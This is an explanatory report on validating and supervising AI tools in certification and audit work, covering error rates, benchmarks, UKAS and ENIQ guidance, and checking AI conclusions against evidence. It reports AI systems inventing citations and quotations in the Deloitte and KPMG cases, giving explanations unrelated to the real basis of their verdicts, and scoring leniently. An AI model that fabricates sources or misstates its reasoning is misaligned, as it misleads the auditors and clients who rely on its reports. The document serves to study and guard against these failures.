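Under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while 59% were above it in the back-checks. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at the others. The dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction,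 and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that pay had its own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not hold in other sectors or countries. Certification involves the same incentive, but the size of the effect could be quite different, partly because accreditation bodies oversee the auditors' employers and many findings under ISO 9001 have no numerical limit to fall just short of.

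AI would not necessarily have fixed the problem in Gujarat. An AI system has no clients to lose, but the certification body that buys and configures it does, and could pick a lenient product or set a high threshold for reporting a nonconformity. An AI system that read the Gujarat reports would also have worked from invented figures. It might have flagged how many readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that is easy to miss one report at a time. But the same pattern could have appeared even with honest reports, if factories were cleaning up just enough to comply or if the state had set limits that most factories could meet. The back-checks ruled out both explanations, and they required people to take instruments to the chimneys.

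### Whether a person and an AI do better together

If a person working with AI did better than either alone, certification bodies could keep their assessors and still gain from automation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this claim. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the pair must also do better than the AI alone.

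*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the standard reference, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations.

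The average combines results that vary with the type of task and with whether the person or the AI was better at it. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks where they had to make a decision, and did better on tasks where they created content. An assessor's work includes both, since ruling that a requirement is met is a decision and drafting the report is creation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the pair beat the better of the two by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, and fell short of it by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. People who are worse than the AI at a task are presumably also worse at telling when to overrule it.

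These experiments used systems that are now old. More recent evidence doesn't suggest that newer systems have solved the problem, although *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) is a far larger meta-analysis, with 1,955 results, that updates itself as studies appear. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the larger loss doesn't show that pairs are getting worse. AI agents found the studies, screened them and extracted the numbers with minimal human involvement, so anyone who doubts AI conclusions has some reason to doubt these.

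Pairs can also fail because the auditor and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI system misses 10% of the valve maker's real nonconformities and an auditor working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated and the certification body follows up everything that either one reports, it misses only 2%. Now suppose the auditor overlooks everything the AI overlooks, perhaps because both work from the first sheet of the calibration register. The pair then misses 10%, the same as the AI alone, and the certification body also has to follow up the auditor's false alarms.

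*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) proves that once the errors of a person and an AI are correlated beyond a critical level, no method of combining their answers beats the better of the two. The proof applies to answers that both have already given. An auditor can avoid the problem by getting evidence that the AI never had, which is a good reason to send her to the workshop instead of having her reread the register.

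For now, the comparison with people alone is more relevant to certification, because the rules forbid AI to act alone at review or decision. By that comparison, giving an auditor an AI tool should help on average. The rules also mean accepting worse performance than AI alone would give, and this gap will probably grow on requirements where AI becomes clearly better than auditors, such as checking 300 calibration dates against the calendar. An auditor who second-guesses the software on those requirements is likely to add errors. She is more useful where she is still the better judge, but to divide the work this way, a certification body needs error rates for both its auditors and the tool.

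### Services that AI already leads

Some assessment services already use AI for more than supporting human assessors. Internal audit departments have to undergo an external quality assessment, in which outsiders judge the department against professional standards. CohnReznick's *Elevate internal audit effectiveness through External Quality Assessments (EQAs)* describes these assessments as covering effectiveness and influence as well as conformity. They are therefore fairly similar to certification, and harder than matching documents to a checklist.

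Cherry Hill Advisory, an American internal audit firm, now sells these assessments led by AI. Gaetano (2026), in *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*, reports that AI agents make up most of the team, including an AI assessor and an AI lead for quality assurance. Weeks earlier, the firm had launched a more cautious service for ordinary internal audits. Cherry Hill Advisory (2026) said that 19 agents in this service cover work from scoping to findings, but experienced practitioners lead every engagement, interpret the results and apply their judgement.

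The newer service still involves people. The internal audit standards that the Institute of Internal Auditors issued in 2024 require at least one member of an external assessment team to be a certified internal auditor, a qualification that only a person can hold. They don't specify how much of the evidence that person must examine. Because an AI system is also in charge of quality assurance, the certified auditor could end up like the decision-maker who approved the valve maker's file in eight seconds. The launch is good evidence that a firm will sell AI-led assessments, but it doesn't show how often the agents are right.

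The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, uses AI on a simpler task. Cloud providers publish their answers to a long security questionnaire in the alliance's public registry. At the registry's first level, these are self-assessments that no independent auditor has checked. In 2025 the alliance introduced Valid-AI-ted, a service in which a language model scores the answers. A provider that passes receives a badge, and one that fails gets feedback and can revise and resubmit its answers. The alliance presents this as a quality check on self-assessments. People at the provider still write the answers, and the registry's second level still requires an outside audit.

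The first level never had an assessor, so AI does not replace one here. A consistent score is probably better than no scrutiny, and it may expose answers that are vague or miss the point of a question. But the model scores what a provider writes about its security, so a provider that fails can raise its score by fixing its systems or, at lower cost, by describing them better.

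## Testing an AI tool before and during use

To validate an AI tool, a certification body runs it on past cases whose answers are already known, measures its error rates, and decides whether it is accurate enough for its intended use. Under clause 5.1 of the UKAS bulletin of June 2025, the body demonstrates that the tool is valid before using it in an assessment. It then monitors the outputs for as long as the tool is in service, under clause 5.2.

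### Preparing the test

The certification body first writes down what the tool is for. In the valve maker's case, the description would limit the tool to English-language files from machining companies. The body also has to describe how auditors will use the results. Auditors who open the evidence behind every row have a second chance to find a nonconformity the tool missed. If they open only the rows marked "not met", no auditor checks the tool's findings on the other rows. UKAS ties the extent of validation to the needs of the application (clause 5.1.5), so the tool needs a much harder test if auditors will open only the "not met" rows.

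*Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), nuclear inspection guidance from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), distinguishes four ways of using machine learning software on ultrasonic and similar data. The software can screen the data independently of an inspector's own analysis, alert her to suspicious areas while she analyses everything, select the only areas she examines, or do the whole analysis alone. In the third case, testing must focus on whether the software finds and locates flaws, because nobody looks at the areas it leaves unmarked. ENIQ concludes that the software needs testing in all four cases, even the first, because its results may sway an inspector who is supposed to be working independently.

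The next step is to build a reference set of past cases with settled answers. Old audit files are the obvious source, but auditors work from samples, so the absence of a recorded nonconformity against a requirement may only mean that nobody checked it. For at least some of the cases, qualified assessors must therefore redo the assessment from the original evidence without seeing the AI conclusions, which is called re-performance. The set needs plenty of real nonconformities, including ones that are easy to miss, such as a lapsed date on the second sheet of a register or a calibration procedure with no record that anyone followed it. It also needs requirements that the client did meet, so that the test can reveal false alarms.

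The cases used to test the tool must be new to it. ENIQ separates the data for training a model, tracking its progress during development, and evaluating it at the end, because a model can do well on examples used in its development and then fail on new ones. Language models have a similar problem. If staff reword the tool's instructions until it handles 50 practice files correctly, they need another 50 files to find out whether it works on new cases.

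The body then runs the tool in the set-up its auditors will use. Clause 4.2.2 of the UKAS bulletin extends validation to the interfaces within the system. If the upload program passes on only the first sheet of each spreadsheet, the tool will miss micrometer 14 even if its language model works well.

### Counting the errors

Suppose two auditors re-perform the valve maker's assessment in full and find that it fails 30 of the 200 requirements. The AI system had reported 20 nonconformities. Setting the two lists side by side gives four counts:

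| | Requirement not met | Requirement met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reported "not met" | 18 | 2 (false alarms) | 20 |
| AI reported "met" | 12 (missed nonconformities) | 168 | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The usual measures all come from these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all conclusions that are right: (18 + 168) / 200 = 93%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real nonconformities that the tool reported: 18 / 30 = 60%.
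- Specificity is the share of met requirements that the tool reported as met: 168 / 170 = 99%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of reported nonconformities that are real: 18 / 20 = 90%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of "met" rows that are right: 168 / 180 = 93%.

The tool missed two in every five nonconformities, yet a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 93% accurate, because accuracy counts all 200 requirements and 170 of them were met. A program that marked every requirement "met" without examining any evidence would be 85% accurate. Accuracy also rises when a client has fewer nonconformities. At a company with only 10, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would still miss four of them, but its accuracy would be 97%.

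Predictive values also change from client to client. At that better-run company, the positive predictive value falls from 90% to about 73%. An auditor who learned at the valve maker to trust the flagged rows would now be wrong about more than a quarter of them. The negative predictive value rises to 98%, which makes the "met" rows look safer even though the tool is no better at finding failures.

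Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for agreement expected by chance. Assigning 20 "not met" labels at random across the valve maker's 200 rows would match the auditors' answers on about 78% of rows. The tool's accuracy was 15 percentage points higher, out of a possible 22, which gives a kappa of 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is harder to inflate than accuracy, but it combines missed nonconformities and false alarms into one number, so a certification body still needs a separate count of each.

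A test of the tool also needs many cases. If the tool finds 18 of 30 known nonconformities, its long-run sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75% (a 95% confidence interval). If it finds 180 of 300, the range narrows to between 54% and 65%. Those 300 nonconformities would have to come from many clients, since 30 failures at one company may share a single cause, such as one neglected register. A small certification body may not have that many on file, and even a large one may not have enough major nonconformities, which are rarer.

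### Deciding what is good enough

The body should set its acceptance limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever it gets. UKAS expects a tool to be consistently accurate enough for valid assessment outcomes (clause 5.1.2), but leaves the body to set the figure. The limits should reflect the harm each type of error does. A false alarm wastes the auditor's time and annoys the client. A missed nonconformity may do little harm if it is an outdated form, or a great deal if it is an uncalibrated instrument that machinists use on safety-critical parts.

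A body might therefore accept a sensitivity of 85% for minor paperwork issues and allow no misses in test cases that involve calibration. The valve maker's tool fails the first limit if its 12 misses are mostly paperwork, and the second if they include micrometer 14. The body could still let auditors use the tool as a second reader after they have gone through the evidence themselves, because 18 of its 20 flags were right. On these figures, however, the body cannot let them skip the 180 rows marked "met".

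TIC Council argues that AI models that give a single answer need an estimate of their uncertainty and thresholds for acceptable risk, because otherwise users may be overconfident in flawed results. If the tool shows a confidence score next to each row, the certification body has to test those scores as well. About 90% of the rows marked as 90% certain should turn out to be right.

The validation record includes the tool's version and settings, the test cases, the error counts and the limits. It should also include the name of the person who judged the tool fit for purpose and authorised its use, a responsibility that UKAS wants the body to assign (clause 2.1.1). Clients also have some claim to this information, because under clause 5.4.1 the body publishes how it verified or validated the outputs and how it monitors and periodically revalidates the system.

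### When the experts disagree

All these measures rely on the reference answers being right, but qualified assessors often disagree. When they do, the "true" count depends partly on which assessors the certification body asked.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured how much legally trained reviewers agree in an area where the rules are new. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI products, such as systems for credit scoring or exam supervision. Three reviewers from a team of six scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with one article of the EU's AI Act. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was 0.651. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three scores were 1, 5 and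 5. One reviewer tended to be harsh and another generous, and leaving out both would have raised alpha to 0.786.

ISO 9001 has decades of practice behind it, so auditors probably agree more often about the valve maker than lawyers do about the AI Act. But even a few disputed cases can change the result. Suppose the two auditors had at first disagreed about five of the 30 nonconformities, and the AI had marked all five as met. Excluding those five, the tool found 18 of 25, which raises its sensitivity from 60% to 72%. A body can deal with this by having two assessors answer every test case separately, reporting how often they agreed, and giving the tool's results with and without the disputed cases.

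Marino and colleagues also gave the task to ten language models and compared each with the experts' median score using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.863 and came within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, reached 0.624. These results do not show that the best models beat the experts, because the two statistics are different and the median of three scores, which discards the outlier, is easier to match than any single expert's score.

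The direction of the errors matters more for certification. The o3 mini model scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and only 1.7% below it, so when its scores differed from the median, they were nearly always too lenient. In an audit, that would mean missed nonconformities. When Marino and colleagues prompted another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, its leniency shrank but its results on the other three measures got worse.

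### From short excerpts to whole files

*AIReg-Bench* gave each model a short text and the single article to compare it with. An auditor usually has to find the evidence first in a large set of documents, and models have done much worse on tests that include this search.

Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ReCon*, obtained three real sets of security policies from certified auditors, together with the auditors' verdicts on all 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an information security standard. Eight language models small enough to run on a desktop computer then judged whether the policies covered each control. A search component selected the passages the models read. The test did not examine what the companies did in practice.

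The best model, Granite 4.1 with eight billion parameters, agreed with the auditors on about 81% of controls in its best set-up, with a kappa of 0.528. Negi and colleagues don't report sensitivity, but their other figures imply that the model recognised about 92% of the conformities and only about 58% of the nonconformities. Those rates are close to those of the invented tool in the valve maker's case. Mistral, a weaker model, agreed with the auditors on 66% of controls, only five percentage points more than it would have scored by answering "conforms" every time. One of the three policy sets had no nonconformities, so a model could get full marks on that set by approving everything.

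The most troubling error arose because the instructions included the text of the requirement, which many models treated as part of the company's policy. One model wrongly attributed a mention of data masking (hiding sensitive values) to a policy when it appeared only in the requirement. Negi and colleagues blame the design of the instructions as well as the models. Confidence scores did not help in spotting such errors. They were 30 for every "does not conform" and 90 or 95 for every "conforms", so they only restated the verdict, and one model gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong.

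Muth and Margraf (2026), in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, found the opposite tendency. Their system used several AI agents to audit a fictitious manufacturer, RecPlast, against IT-Grundschutz, the German government's method for information security. The German security agency, which invented RecPlast, supplied the expected answers for 3,497 requirements: "yes" for 2,854, "partially" for 166, "no" for 97, and "dispensable" for 380. The most accurate model, GPT-4.1, got 32% right, while answering "yes" throughout would have scored 82%. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, so at most 6% of those answers can have been correct. An auditor who had to follow up every "no" would lose more time than the tool saved.

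Muth and Margraf say this happened because the models could not distinguish a document that mentions a security measure from one that proves the company carried it out. People find this hard too, and an auditor with only the same documents might have hesitated over some of the requirements. The models also made errors at an earlier stage, when they had to map which of the company's systems depended on which. They often added typical connections, for example between a web server and a certain kind of database, without evidence that this company had them.

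Muth and Margraf scored each stage of the audit separately to keep errors in one stage from affecting the results of the next. In live use, the errors would add up. The best model at listing the company's equipment, rooms and processes found only 57% of them, and a tool cannot assess a server that is missing from its list. A certification body whose tool works in several stages should therefore test the whole chain as well as each stage.

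Another reason to break the results down is that errors can cluster by type of requirement, so a tool with a good average score could still miss nearly all the problems with one type. *AIReg-Bench* and *ReCon* compared models with people, whereas *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) compared them with one another, on a checklist for the scripts that build and test software. Four models gave differing answers on 988 checklist items, and some models consistently flagged too much in certain categories of rule and too little in others.

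The models in these tests were small or have since been superseded, and a tool built on a current model may do considerably better. The results depend on the material as much as on the model. A certification body could not apply any of these figures to its own tool and clients.

### Blind trials in non-destructive testing

Engineers who inspect metal for cracks have a longer tradition of testing their inspectors and equipment. One of their main tools, the probability-of-detection curve, plots the chance of finding a flaw against its size. An AI system that reads X-rays of valve castings might find a fifth of the cracks that are half a millimetre long and nearly all of those above three millimetres. If a two-millimetre crack can make the casting fail, the engineer uses the curve to find the chance of detecting a crack of that size. The overall detection rate is less useful because it would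 mostly depend on how many tiny cracks were in the test.

ENIQ names this curve as one suitable measure for machine learning. Another is the receiver operating characteristic, a plot of detections against false alarms as the alarm threshold changes. It shows a body how many more false alarms it would have to accept to miss fewer flaws.

The test should be a blind trial, in which nethe developers nor the software have had any information about the test data. Traditional practice has two trials, an open one for the procedure and a blind one for the inspector. ENIQ recommends merging them for AI, because the operator has less influence on the result. To pass, the system must typically find every flaw at or above the target size. The organisers can add smaller flaws to see how much margin the system has, and they deliberately include especially difficult flaws. A flaw is difficult for a human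 inspector when it is hard to detect for physical reasons. A learning system can also have difficulty with a type of flaw that was rare in its training data, even if any inspector would spot it.

A perfect score in such a trial can overstate a system's detection rate. A system that finds only 90% of flaws has about a 5% chance of finding all 29 flaws in a trial. To be reasonably sure that the detection rate is above 90%, the organisers therefore need a trial with about 29 flaws and no misses. To be as sure that it is above 99%, they need around 300 flaws and no misses.

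ENIQ's guidance explains how to run trials but reports no trial results. In 2021 it described the field's experience with machine learning as limited. ENIQ (2026) still lists the guidance among the recommended practices in the fifth issue of its general methodology for qualifying inspections. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance note for the use of machine learning and AI in NDE* covers a wider range of industries, including shipping, and also treats validation and data quality as new considerations that AI brings.

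Certification bodies could borrow most of this. They can grade test cases by difficulty instead of by size in millimetres. Some nonconformities are visible in a single date, others only when someone compares two documents, and the hardest to find are records that should exist but don't. The valve maker's auditors would learn much more about where to look from the sensitivity for each grade than from the overall 60%.

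### Changes after approval

A validation result applies only to the version of the tool that was tested. ENIQ requires the software to be frozen, meaning that the model no longer learns, so that its performance cannot change during or after the trial. It suggests that developers who want to improve the model could train a second copy on new inspection data while the approved copy stays in use. The second copy's results are not used in inspections until it has passed its own trial.

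Certification bodies that rent a language model over the internet often can't prevent it from changing. The supplier may replace the model without changing the product name, and the valve maker's table could then come out differently in June than in May. UKAS holds the body responsible for changes, which need authorisation, a record of the risks and validation before they take effect (clause 4.2.2). If a change affects the original validation, the body must perform a new one (clause 5.1.6). The body must also make sure that an outside provider complies (clause 4.2.4), so it needs a contract that fixes the model version or at least requires notice of changes.

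A contract doesn't reveal changes that the supplier forgets to mention, but the certification body can check for them by running a fixed set of cases with known answers through the tool every week. The body first needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. A larger difference from the previous week's answers then suggests a change. The body should keep part of the set secret from the supplier, who might otherwise tune the product to it.

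Changing the components around the model can also affect its results. In tests by Negi and colleagues, the best model's agreement with the auditors ranged from about 76% to 81%, depending on which search components supplied it with passages. Their models run on the user's own computer, so a certification body could keep the entire system unchanged, but the model would be weaker than the ones it could rent.

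A tool that the certification body validated on machining companies may perform badly on hospitals or food factories, where records look different and the same clause requires different evidence. ENIQ expects performance to deteriorate on any data that the training set represented poorly. The safest course is to treat each new sector as a new intended use, with its own test cases, and to have auditors there do full manual assessments until the test results are available.

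Monitoring is meant to catch what these precautions miss. UKAS wants the body to record results so that trends are detectable, using statistical techniques where practicable (clause 5.2.1), and to plan how often it monitors the tool based on the tool's importance and past performance (clause 5.2.2). If the results fall outside limits set in advance, the body acts before incorrect outcomes reach a report (clause 5.2.3). A tool that gives questionable results goes out of service until the body has corrected and verified it (clause 5.1.3), and the body may have to reopen earlier assessments.

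ENIQ proposes using the rate of false calls, or false alarms, as an early warning that an inspection system has begun to fail. Sound metal is far more common than flawed metal, so a failing system has many more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a crack. In certification, clients would help because they contest false alarms. But the warning works only if a failing tool produces more false alarms as well as more misses. A language model that becomes more lenient after an update would raise fewer false alarms and miss more nonconformities, and everyone involved might think it had improved. The certification body should therefore question a drop in nonconformities per audit as much as a rise. It must also have assessors check a sample of live conclusions, including rows marked "met".

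### What the largest audit firms measure

Financial auditors have used automated tools on a large scale for longer than certification bodies have. *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025), by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examines how the six largest firms test theirs. "Certification" here means approving a tool for use in audits, so it corresponds to tool validation. Before deploying a tool, all six firms tested whether it worked as intended and produced reliable outputs, for example by comparing its output with the expected result. Some had no formal documented policy for this. Only two stated a tool's limitations or restrictions of use in their certification templates, while others left this to training and guidance material.

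The firms did much less once a tool was in use. The FRC found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact" (quoted in Scottish Financial News' *FRC*), and the monitoring they did mainly tracked usage for licensing. A firm could therefore know how many of its teams had opened a tool without knowing whether their audits had improved. The FRC noted that firms were working on ways to monitor the effect on audit quality and on updating their approval processes for the particular risks of AI.

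The FRC has since asked for more in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the guidance advises firms to test whether AI tools consistently produce suitable outputs, monitor them for unexpected behaviour, and assess any effect on audit quality. The accompanying *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) lists certification, system design, staff education and human oversight as four routes to confidence in the output, and leaves the extent of each to professional judgement.

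A tool's effect on audit quality has to be tested separately from its accuracy. A tool with a sensitivity of 95% could still make audits worse if auditors stopped looking for anything it wasn't built to find, such as a micrometer missing from the register. To measure the effect, a certification body would have to compare audits done with and without the tool. It could choose at random which clients are audited with the tool, then send a second auditor, unannounced, to repeat part of the work in both groups, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

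## Checking an AI conclusion against its evidence

A certification body can learn from testing how often its tool is wrong, but not which conclusions are wrong. In the valve maker's table, 168 of the 180 rows marked "met" are right and 12 are missed nonconformities. An assessor can't tell which are which from the wording, so she has to trace each row back to its evidence. According to Anastasopoulos (2026), in *AI Risks in Conformity Assessment Implementation*, she should find an auditable link between the requirement, the objective evidence and the conclusion.

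### Seven questions for each row

An assessor can break that link into questions and take them in order:

1. Does the requirement match the text of the edition in force?
2. Does the cited evidence exist?
3. Does it mean what the AI claims?
4. Is it current, authentic and within scope?
5. Is there enough of it?
6. Does the conclusion follow from it?
7. What would show the opposite?

She checks the requirement in the standard itself, because an AI system can misquote it convincingly. Anastasopoulos has seen clients use AI to write their replies to accreditation findings. He reports, without giving counts, that such texts frequently misquote ISO standards and sometimes cite clauses that don't exist, in language that seems technically sound at first glance. He also warns that AI may apply European ideas about product conformity in markets with different rules.

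A quotation can also be accurate but out of date. In February 2024, ISO amended the 2015 edition of ISO 9001 to make companies determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for them. A tool that quotes clause 4.1 without this requirement is using superseded text, even though both versions are dated 2015. Sometimes two editions are in force at once, as with the standard for certifying people, and the assessor needs to know which one applies to the client.

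Next she opens the cited document at the cited page. She cannot do this with a reference such as "calibration records, 2026", because it does not identify a specific record. If the passage is there, she also reads the text around it, since the sentence before may limit it to one workshop or one type of part. Then she checks the document's date, origin and coverage. A calibration certificate may be real and contain exactly what the AI reports, yet have expired or belong to an instrument at a site outside the scope of the audit. She can test authenticity only superficially from her desk, for example by comparing the certificate number and date with the register.

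The amount of evidence needed depends on how much the requirement covers. One valid certificate shows that a laboratory calibrated one micrometer, which is little evidence about a company with 300 instruments. Even plentiful evidence may support only a narrower conclusion than the one in the row. The tool may also have collected five passages in favour of "met" without looking for any against it. The assessor therefore looks for what she would expect to find if the company did not meet the requirement.

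The same questions apply to the 20 rows marked "not met", but some of those may be wrong because the tool never received a file. Before the assessor writes up a nonconformity, she asks the client for the missing record.

### A programme that nobody carried out

ISO 9001 requires a company to audit itself at planned intervals and to keep evidence of the results (clause 9.2). In the valve maker's table, the AI system has marked this requirement "met" and given these reasons: "The company operates a comprehensive internal audit programme. The quality manager audits every process at least once a year, reports the results to top management and follows up corrective actions." It cites pages 2 to 4 of the internal audit procedure and the audit schedule for the past twelve months.

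| Question | What the assessor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The row quotes clause 9.2 in full, from the right edition | Pass |
| Existence | Both documents open, and the page numbers are right | Pass |
| Meaning | Page 3 reads: "The quality manager audits every process at least once a year" | Apparent pass |
| Current, authentic, in scope | The procedure is the approved version, and the schedule covers the whole site | Pass |
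| Enough | The row cites no audit report, checklist or notes | Fail |
| Conclusion follows | The documents show a plan to audit, but no audits | Fail |
| The opposite | If nobody did the audits, there would be no reports and the departments would remember no visits | Not yet known |

The AI system mistook an instruction for a statement of fact because companies write procedures in the present tense. On page 3, "the quality manager audits every process" is an instruction, but the AI's summary repeats it almost word for word as a report of what he does. The models that Muth and Margraf tested on German security requirements made the same mistake.

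At this point the assessor knows only that the evidence doesn't show conformity. The valve maker may have done every audit but not uploaded the reports. She asks for the last two reports, and the company has none. The foreman of the grinding shop, which was due for an audit in March, tells her that nobody came. The quality manager left last autumn, and no one took over the programme. She changes the row to "not met". The nonconformity is probably major, because a company that has not audited itself for a year has lost one of its main ways of noticing other failures.

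This row passed every test of its citations. If the certification body had told its assessors to check only that the links worked and the quotations were accurate, they would have approved it.

### Why the AI's reasons are not enough

An AI system's explanation of a doubtful row may not show how it reached its verdict. The system will usually give a clear reply when asked, but a language model generates that reply the same way it generated the verdict, by producing text that fits what came before. If the verdict was "met", the model is likely to continue with reasons for "met". Some systems write out their reasoning before the verdict, which may improve the answer, but the written steps still may not be the ones that determined it.

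A model's explanation can differ greatly from the actual basis for its verdict. In tests by Negi and colleagues, some models mistook the text of a requirement, which was in their instructions, for the company's policy. Anyone who relied on such a model's explanation would have believed that the verdict was based on the policy.

A certification body can test whether an answer depends on the evidence cited for it by removing that evidence and running the assessment again. Suppose the system cites page 3 of an internal audit procedure to support its answer that a requirement is "met". If the system still answers "met" with page 3 deleted, and now cites page 6, its first answer probably did not depend on page 3 alone. The test is useful for validating a tool but too slow to run for every requirement. It can also show only that a passage influenced the answer, not that the passage was good evidence.

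People also invent reasons after the fact. An auditor who distrusted a manager's tone may write down a more respectable reason, which is why auditors also have to support their findings with evidence. But a colleague can question an auditor about things she saw that are not in the documents, while an AI system that has read only the files has no such observations to add.

The assessor needs to know whether the evidence supports the AI's answer, not how the AI reached it. A row can be right even if the stated reasons had nothing to do with the verdict, and she can accept it once she has read the evidence and reached the same conclusion. But she can't treat a good explanation as a sign that the other rows are right.

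Here a link to the source passage helps her more than a summary. If she has only the summary, she can judge little except how plausible it sounds, and language models are best at writing plausible prose. The link lets her read the client's own words, see the heading "Procedure" at the top of page 3, and realise that she is reading instructions. She can then do the reasoning herself.

The most useful link opens the document at the exact passage and shows the surrounding text, title, version and date. An ordinary text search can confirm that a quotation is word for word. Because the tool selected the passage, the assessor also has to look beyond it for contrary evidence. Reading the AI's answer before the passage can influence how she interprets it.

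### How invented references pass human readers

The best-documented cases of people missing fabricated evidence come from consultancy reports, not certifications, but one involved work close to an assessment. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine an IT system that automates welfare penalties and compare it with legislation and policy. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August, a welfare academic told a journalist that some of the report's sources did not seem to exist.

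In *Urgent response requested*, Rishniw (2025) forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte on the department's behalf. The report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five pages, and she had confirmed that neither existed. Both were plausible because Crawford had written a real book on the rule of law and blog posts with titles similar to the invented ones, and the references named a publisher, a year and exact pages. An article attributed to another scholar, Carolyn Adams, did not appear to exist either.

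A fourth reference gave the correct author, journal, volume and first page for a real article by Terry Carney, but the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte had used the article to support a point about modular software design, whereas Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Someone had to read the article, not just find it, to notice this mismatch.

Deloitte explained in a letter, later released as the Department of Finance's *Deloitte Letter* (2025), that staff had given AI tools the source list and draft citations and asked the tools to complete them in line with a style guide. The request to "complete" them probably caused the problem, because a language model fills gaps with whatever text is likely to appear there. Deloitte classed the work as a publishing task, and people may well read tidied footnotes less suspiciously than new findings.

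The staff had also used AI to shorten an existing summary of a court case, so the tool did not work directly from the court's documents. The published version contained errors that Deloitte later had to correct. CFO Dive reports that the original report also included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte wrote in its letter that its staff had been trained to compare AI output with source materials, and that their examination corrected some errors but "not all were identified". Six weeks later Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if the staff read through the references and fixed what looked odd without looking each one up. An invented reference can pass that kind of check if it is formatted correctly.

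The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte gave a refund. Deloitte also issued a corrected report in September 2025, after an internal examination directed by its chief risk officer. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page lists another corrected report in February 2026 but does not describe the corrections.

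Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true, since much of the work consisted of analysing computer code. But if so, the findings did not depend on the references cited for them. In an audit file, this would be a separate defect, because a reviewer relies on the citations to learn what evidence supports a finding.

KPMG's case is useful because an outside group examined every reference. In October 2025 the firm published a report on customer experience and AI agents, which it withdrew in 2026. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. GPTZero sells software for finding fabricated references, so it gains from such discoveries, but Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* states that the *Financial Times* verified the inaccuracies.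 GPTZero believes an AI tool wrote the citations, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) records the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

The figure of five makes the list sound worse in one respect than it was. Another 28 citations had wrong titles, authors or dates but resembled real sources that GPTZero could find. The other 12 were too vague to identify. In a separate table, GPTZero judged whether the sources supported the claims attached to them. Matching its two tables, row by row, gives these counts:

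| Citation | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Real source likely, details wrong (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to identify (12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 that had wrong details. The numbers are small, and GPTZero did not try to verify every claim. Still, an assessor who checked only whether the sources existed would have kept some citations that did not fully support their claims and rejected some that did.

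KPMG cited sources that did not support its claims. It cited a Microsoft article on the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents, but the agents in the article were human. It cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway for the same purpose, although the release does not mention AI. A case study on the Austrian electricity company Verbund described a product that belongs to a Swedish start-up backed by Verbund's investment arm. In each case the source is on roughly the right subject, so a reviewer who only glanced at the title would miss the problem.

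Expert reviewers also miss invented citations. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports GPTZero's claim that more than 100 invented citations appeared in at least 53 papers at that conference, although each paper had passed three or more expert referees. The referees' main task is to judge the research, and they may never have tried to check the references.

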